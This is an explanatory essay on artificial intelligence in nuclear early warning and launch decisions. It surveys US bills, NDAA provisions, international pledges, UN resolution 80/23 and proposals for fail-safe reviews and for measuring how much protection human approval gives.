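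Such models are most likely to influence a real crisis through planning and training. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a wargame in which fifteen NATO defence attachés and senior officers faced a Russia played by ChatGPT in a dispute over a drilling platform near Svalbard. Officers who practise against a simulated opponent may expect the real one to behave the same way. If a model rarely concedes anything, as in Payne's games, they could learn to assume that Russia never backs down.

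### Could it make a mistaken launch less likely?

Better software could also prevent some of the errors that have frightened warning crews. According to Agahi, a program could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, combine the result with data from other sensors, and monitor the sensors for odd readings that point to a fault. Such a check might have caught the false totals of June 1980, though the program NORAD installed to intercept that fault failed to detect it.

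Software could save a lot of human attention. In 1979 and early 1980, American officers held conferences on possible threats at a rate of about 98 a year. If software could correctly explain nine out of ten of the detections that prompted them, the officers would have about ten a year left and could study each one properly. Faster assessment could also give a president more time. On Blair's timeline, warning teams take about three minutes to report after the satellites detect a launch. If software cut that to one minute and nothing else changed, the president's six minutes would become eight. Radar confirmation would come no sooner, because the missiles would still have to fly into view.

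Scharre and Depp have argued since 2024 that artificial intelligence brings opportunities as well as risks to the nuclear chain of command. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, thinks adding AI to early warning could help prevent escalation if governments understand the risks better. Some uses are fairly safe. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, sees benefits in predicting when equipment will need repair, where a wrong answer usually wastes a spare part or an inspection. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government is likely to delegate a launch to a machine. It warns instead that arms racing and miscalculation will make people more likely to start a war.

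The effect of better warning depends on how leaders use it. A president with two more minutes to decide could use them to question whether the alarm is real. But a military that trusts its new sensors could decide that launching on warning is safe enough to rely on, and the extra accuracy would then support a riskier posture. Artificial intelligence may also add to the pressure to decide quickly. The ChinaTalk discussion considers whether it could one day help an enemy find the submarines that allow a president to wait.

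AI warning programs remain hard to test. Peacetime operation shows how often they raise false alarms, but not how often they would miss a real attack. Retraining a program also changes it, so one version's years of reliable service are weaker evidence of how the next will perform. A legislature that approved the original software might never learn that the retrained version behaves differently.

A country could limit the danger by using software only to cast doubt on an alarm, never to strengthen one. The program could flag a sensor that looked faulty or heat that came from a forest fire, but officers would need other evidence to conclude that an attack was under way. This rule suits a country that can still retaliate after absorbing a strike. Automation bias would remain, because crews used to seeing the program flag false alarms might treat the absence of a flag as confirmation of an attack.

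## Laws, declarations and public opinion on human control

No treaty requires a nuclear-armed state to keep a person in charge of launching its weapons. Several governments have promised to do so, the United Nations has passed a resolution demanding it, and the US Congress has enacted a mild version of this requirement and is considering a stricter one. Most of these measures are meant to keep the launch decision with a person, but they do much less to specify how much evidence or time that person should have.

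### The bill of 2023

In spring 2023 Senator Edward Markey and three colleagues introduced the *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023* (U.S. Senate, 2023). It would have barred the government from spending money to launch a nuclear weapon, or to select or engage targets for a launch, using an autonomous weapons system without "meaningful human control".

The bill used a Pentagon directive's definition of an autonomous weapons system, which covers any system that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Because the definition depends on what a system does and not on its technology, it would have covered a trigger built from 1980s relays and seismic sensors as well as one based on machine learning, despite the bill's title.

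The bill defined "meaningful human control" as human control over the selection and engagement of targets and over the "time, location, and manner of use". The word "time" matters most for the American dead hand that Lowther and McGiffin proposed. In its automatic mode, the president would choose the targets and the kind of reply long in advance, but the enemy's attack would set the moment of launch. The bill would probably have prohibited this mode. A defender could answer that a president who switches it on during a crisis has chosen the time, though only loosely.

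The bill's heading referred to money used "to deploy" such weapons, but its operative sentence covered only money spent to use them. Government lawyers could have argued that designing and installing an automatic launch system was still legal, and a ban that applies only when the system fires comes too late. The bill also did not restrict launch on warning, because a system that waits for a president's order is not autonomous under the Pentagon's definition.

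The House version had 20 Democratic and 5 Republican co-sponsors, according to AIP's page on the bill (2023). The page records no action after the bill was introduced on 26 April. AGORA (2023), a database of laws and policies on artificial intelligence, lists the bill as defunct.

### What Congress has enacted

In December 2024 Congress adopted a weaker measure as Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025. Its main sentence, quoted in the Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment*, makes it American policy that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". The sentence names three safeguards: the weapons' ability to function, the checks that an order is genuine, and the principle of "requiring positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

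The Center describes this as a direction that nuclear weapons must remain under meaningful human control. The campaign group Encode goes further in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, writing that the measure ensures that final authorisation stays with humans. Both descriptions are stronger than the section's wording. Its title, reproduced in AGORA's *Sense of Congress with respect to use of artificial intelligence*, presents it as an opinion of Congress, and its main verb is "should". Congress uses a statement of policy like this to tell the executive what it wants, but the statement normally creates no offence and gives citizens no grounds to sue.

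The third safeguard also covers less than it seems to, because it applies only to the people who carry out a president's decision, such as the officers who turn the launch keys, once the president has made it. A dead hand would violate the principle because nobody would act, but a president could approve a launch after a glance at a computer's assessment without violating it. Encode itself points out that the policy allows artificial intelligence in early warning and strategic communications.

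Even so, Section 1638 is the only measure on human control discussed here that a whole national legislature has passed. Encode, an advocacy group, reports that it led a coalition and worked with the armed services committees of both chambers on the wording. This is the group's account of its own success, but it suggests that organised citizens can influence such a text. The passage of Section 1638 is weak evidence of public consent, because the section was a small part of a very large annual bill that legislators may have supported for other reasons, such as soldiers' pay.

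The next year's act, for fiscal 2026, did not strengthen the policy. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, count nearly two dozen provisions on artificial intelligence in it. The most relevant one requires the Pentagon to notify Congress, in unclassified form, within 30 days of waiving its own rules for an autonomous weapon. None of the provisions they discuss concerns a nuclear launch.

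The same act, by contrast, sets binding limits on missile numbers. According to FAS's *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?*, Congress wrote into permanent law a ban on deploying fewer than 400 land-based missiles or maintaining fewer than 450 launch facilities. Congress can therefore bind the Pentagon on nuclear matters, but so far it has issued only a statement of policy about who or what may fire these missiles, even though they create pressure to fire quickly.

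### The stricter ban now before Congress

That may change with the act for fiscal 2027. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft that would prohibit using artificial intelligence or autonomous technology for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", as Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The language came largely from two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it.

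Senator Elissa Slotkin had proposed a similar ban in March. Her office's *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026) argued that the decision to launch should remain "solely with the Commander in Chief, not machines". She voted against the committee's bill, but her office's *Slotkin Statement on Voting No in the Armed Services Committee* (2026) claimed its guardrails as her own work.

The committee's ban is firmer than Section 1638 but narrower than the 2023 bill. Liang notes that it does not stop the military from using artificial intelligence to choose nuclear targets, which a separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would prohibit. If software drew up the only strike plan that a president had time to consider, the president would still have made the decision to launch.

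Other parts of the draft, which cover autonomous weapons and military artificial intelligence in general, would require that operators be able to supervise a system, see adequate data about what it is doing, intervene and take manual control. The Pentagon would have to keep records of how its systems select targets and set up a register of failures and near misses. NORAD had no such record of its computer errors before June 1980. A Pentagon office would test whether systems work under realistic conditions. The administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

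The House preferred to leave more to the Pentagon. According to Basumallik and colleagues, its draft would give the department a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons, including procedures to identify which commanders are responsible for authorising, supervising and ending the use of force. By mid-October the full House had passed its bill, while the Senate's had got no further than committee, according to Cooper and Burke (2026) in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*. A later House text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), is dated 8 December. The Senate committee's ban will become law only if both chambers pass a version that includes it and the president signs that version.

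### Promises by governments

The American promise of 2022 to keep a human in the loop is broader than any of these measures in one respect, because it covers informing a president's decision as well as executing it. It also applies to decisions either to begin or to end nuclear use. Britain, France and the United States jointly promised that year, in a paper for the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, to maintain "human control and involvement" in informing and executing decisions on nuclear use.

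These are executive policy statements. No legislature voted on them, no court can enforce them, and a later government can revise them without anyone's approval. Such policies can change quickly. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite its general directive on autonomous weapons, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force and had last been revised only three years earlier.

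In February 2023 the State Department issued a declaration on military artificial intelligence for other countries to endorse. It included a sentence on human control of nuclear weapons, which the Markey bill quotes. The department left that sentence out of the version it published that November, which dozens of countries had endorsed.

On 16 November 2024, President Biden and President Xi met in Lima and affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD's AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) linked this agreement to the policy that Congress was about to enact in Section 1638. The Lima statement matters because China had not joined the Western pledge, but it covers much less. It omits the work of informing a decision, so a warning system without human analysts would comply as long as a person decided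 whether to fire. It also contains no arrangement for inspection, and Biden left office two months later.

### The United Nations vote

On 1 December 2025 the General Assembly took up the subject in resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (UN General Assembly, 2025). The resolution has four operative paragraphs:

1. It demands that human control and oversight be maintained over nuclear command systems, including those that use artificial intelligence, until nuclear weapons are eliminated.
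2. It urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies affirming that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use, and to report voluntarily on how they carry these out.
3. It calls for common understandings and confidence-building measures.
4. It puts the subject on the agenda for the Assembly's 2026 session.

The resolution's first paragraph is the broadest statement on human control so far, because it covers whole command systems, whether or not they use artificial intelligence. An older automatic trigger would breach it too. But the resolution does not define control or oversight, and although it uses the verb "demands", it is not legally binding.

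The Assembly's voting record shows 118 states in favour of the resolution, 9 against and 44 abstaining. No nuclear-armed state voted for it. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) lists the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea among the opponents, and China, India and Pakistan among those abstaining.

The resolution's opponents gave different reasons. Russia said the Assembly should not discuss the matter until the nuclear-armed states had discussed it among themselves. The United States, Britain and France objected that the resolution did not reflect the benefits that artificial intelligence might bring to nuclear command systems, and China's reasoning was similar. Pakistan complained that the resolution ignored risks outside command systems, as well as differences in how nuclear-armed states run those systems and how much they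 disclose.

The complaint about benefits has some basis. The resolution acknowledges that artificial intelligence could help to verify disarmament, but does not mention that it might catch a false alarm. That is a weak reason to oppose the demand for human control, since a country can use software to check its sensors and still leave the decision to a person. Britain and France also voted against a text that quoted their own pledge. Mennesson and Harjani suspect that the nuclear-armed states wanted to prevent even a non-binding resolution from creating expectations about their conduct. Their explanation fits the text, because the request to publish policies and report on them goes well beyond what any of these states had promised.

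A better-known American objection concerned a separate, general resolution on military artificial intelligence, which the Assembly adopted by 167 votes to 5. According to *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025), the US delegation explained its vote against that resolution by warning of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". Britain and France were not among the five opponents, so their resistance was specific to nuclear command.

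The resolution let governments speak for citizens who cannot vote in the nuclear-armed states but could be harmed by a mistaken launch. None of the governments that supported it has nuclear weapons, and they could not compel the nuclear-armed states to follow it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty offers them another forum, but its review conferences, including the one in 2026, adopt a final document only by consensus. Any of the five nuclear powers in the treaty can therefore block a commitment, and India, Israel and Pakistan have never joined.

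### Where Russia stands

Russia's position is harder to establish than those of the other large nuclear powers. The Center for Strategic and International Studies counts it among the seven nuclear-armed states that have said in some form that people will stay in control. In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department official, invited Russia and China to match the Western pledge, and China partly did so in Lima. A year later, the General Assembly listed such pledges from China, the United States, Britain and France, but none from Russia.

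Russia's explanation of its vote was about where the discussion should take place, so the vote doesn't show that Russia wants to let machines launch its weapons. If Podvig is right that Perimeter has never operated in an automatic mode, Russia could make the same promise as the others without changing anything. But outsiders don't know how much freedom the officers at Perimeter's reserve command post have, so they couldn't tell whether Russia was keeping the promise.

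### Who could check?

| Measure | Legal force | Who could check compliance | Who approved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markey bill, 2023 | None; it lapsed | Congress, through its control of spending, if the bill had passed | Only its sponsors |
| Joint pledges by the US, Britain and France, 2022 | Political promise | Each government checks itself | The three governments |
| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | Political promise | No inspection by either side | The two leaders |
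| Section 1638, 2024 | Policy statement in a statute | Congress, if the Pentagon discloses enough | Both chambers of Congress and the president |
| UN resolution 80/23, 2025 | Not binding | Nobody, though states may report voluntarily | 118 governments |
| Senate committee's ban, 2026 | None unless enacted | Congress and the Pentagon's own testers | One Senate committee |

Checking another country's promise would be very difficult. Inspectors can count missiles in silos, but a launch system that waits for a person's approval may use the same sensors, radios and missiles as one that does not. The difference could be a few lines of software or the position of a switch. Mennesson and Harjani add that states design their nuclear command systems to be isolated and opaque, which protects them from attack but also makes them harder to inspect.

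A legislature is better placed to check its own government because it can question officials under oath, withhold money and send staff with security clearances to see the equipment. Johnson's lawsuit was argued without this access, and the court found no evidence of a policy that had been in the war plan for six years.

### A system that would pass every test

Suppose a future American system works like this. Satellites and radars report incoming missiles, and a program merges their data into one assessment. A warning officer has thirty seconds to confirm or reject it, without seeing the readings behind it. She has confirmed every assessment in two years of drills, and her superiors question anyone who rejects one. The program then sends the president a one-line warning, a recommended strike and a countdown showing ninety seconds until the American missiles in silos are lost. Nobody in the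 room has any other evidence. The president approves the strike, and two officers in each launch centre turn their keys.

This system would satisfy both the Senate committee's ban and the standard that Biden and Xi agreed on, because a person decided to launch. The launch officers supplied the "positive human actions" described in Section 1638. The warning officer and the president were both involved when the program informed the decision, as the 2022 pledges require. Even the Markey bill would probably allow the launch, since the president approved the targets and chose the moment.

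If the program was wrong, neither the officer nor the president could find out. Both could refuse, and a president with strong nerves might refuse any launch under these conditions. But neither had a reason to doubt this alarm more than any other, so their approval did little to protect against a mistake.

The system would need only modest changes to give the officer and the president a real choice. It could show each sensor's report separately, so that any disagreement would be visible. The officer could have a direct line to the radar crews, and the military could treat rejecting an assessment as a normal part of her job. The president could also see an option to wait, with an estimate of the forces that would survive. These changes would slow the decision, and the shortest timelines leave no room for delay. In those cases, the only way to give the president a real choice is to stop relying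 on missiles that must be fired at once.

### Giving the phrase some content

Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (November 2026) argues that agreements between states must turn the broad principle of human launch authority into "operational safeguards". The Senate committee's general rules on autonomous weapons suggest what these could involve. An engineer can test whether an operator can stop a system or see the data behind its output, and an auditor can test whether it keeps records, but neither can test for "human control" until someone has defined it. A treaty with such requirements would make clear to both sides what they had promised, though it would still need a means of checking compliance.

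Governments could also measure how much protection human approval gives. In exercises, they could present crews and senior officials with a mix of false alarms and simulated attacks, without telling them which was which. The simulated attacks are necessary because someone who refused every launch would otherwise get a perfect score. If participants refused to launch in 19 of every 20 false alarms, human approval would prevent 95 per cent of the mistaken launches that an automatic system would make. No exercise can reproduce the fear of a real attack, but if participants refused in only one of every 20, preventing just 5 per cent of mistaken launches, it would strongly suggest that human approval was mainly a formality.

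The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a research and campaign group, wants governments to look beyond the launch decision. In *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026), the group's senior director Isabelle Williams called for new "fail-safe reviews" in every country with nuclear weapons. These comprehensive, independent and periodic reviews examine how to protect nuclear weapons and related systems from accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. Williams argues that it is unclear what human control means if leaders rely on assessments written by artificial intelligence, or if the technology's speed leaves them no other way to keep up.

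She also doubts some assumptions behind earlier reviews, such as that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can test them adequately. A new review would therefore have to trace the use of artificial intelligence across the whole nuclear enterprise, including intelligence analysis, cyber operations and targeting.

Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, told a conference in July 2026 that faster systems could weaken human oversight of nuclear plans as well as of the final decision. In *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), he quotes the commander of American nuclear forces, who said in March 2026 that artificial intelligence and machine learning "are now integral" to the command's mission because they make it possible to analyse vast streams of data. None of the pledges or bills would stop the command from using AI for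 this analysis.

Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations, led a fail-safe review in the United States in the early 1990s, and Congress ordered another in the defence act for fiscal 2022. The main advantage of such reviews over a pledge is that people with access to secrets look for faults in the actual system. But a review can only recommend, and if its findings stay classified, the public has to trust that the government acted on them. A legislature could make a review more useful by requiring an unclassified summary and forbidding the deployment of new launch or warning software until the reviewers had reported.

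### What the public thinks

Pollsters have rarely asked people directly whether artificial intelligence should be allowed to launch nuclear weapons. The British surveys of 2023 and 2024 covered a related subject, how people reacted to a Russian threat, but not whether Britain should have an automated system of its own. The many polls about artificial intelligence in general are no substitute, because a person's trust in chatbots may not predict whether they want a guaranteed reply to a nuclear attack.

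A survey that asked only whether a computer should be able to launch nuclear weapons without human approval would probably find a large majority against it, and most governments could agree with that majority without changing anything they do. It would be more useful to describe a president with six minutes to decide and a computer's assessment, and ask whether the country should fire before the first explosion or wait. Respondents would need to know that the country could lose its silo missiles by waiting, that its submarines could still retaliate, and that warning computers have been wrong before. The survey could also ask whether the president, Congress or the voters should choose between these policies.

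Without such surveys, nobody can say whether Section 1638 or the Senate committee's ban reflects what Americans want. Legislators who support a ban can reasonably guess that the public agrees. They have much less evidence of public opinion when they decide how a president should respond to a warning, a choice that existing forces already require.
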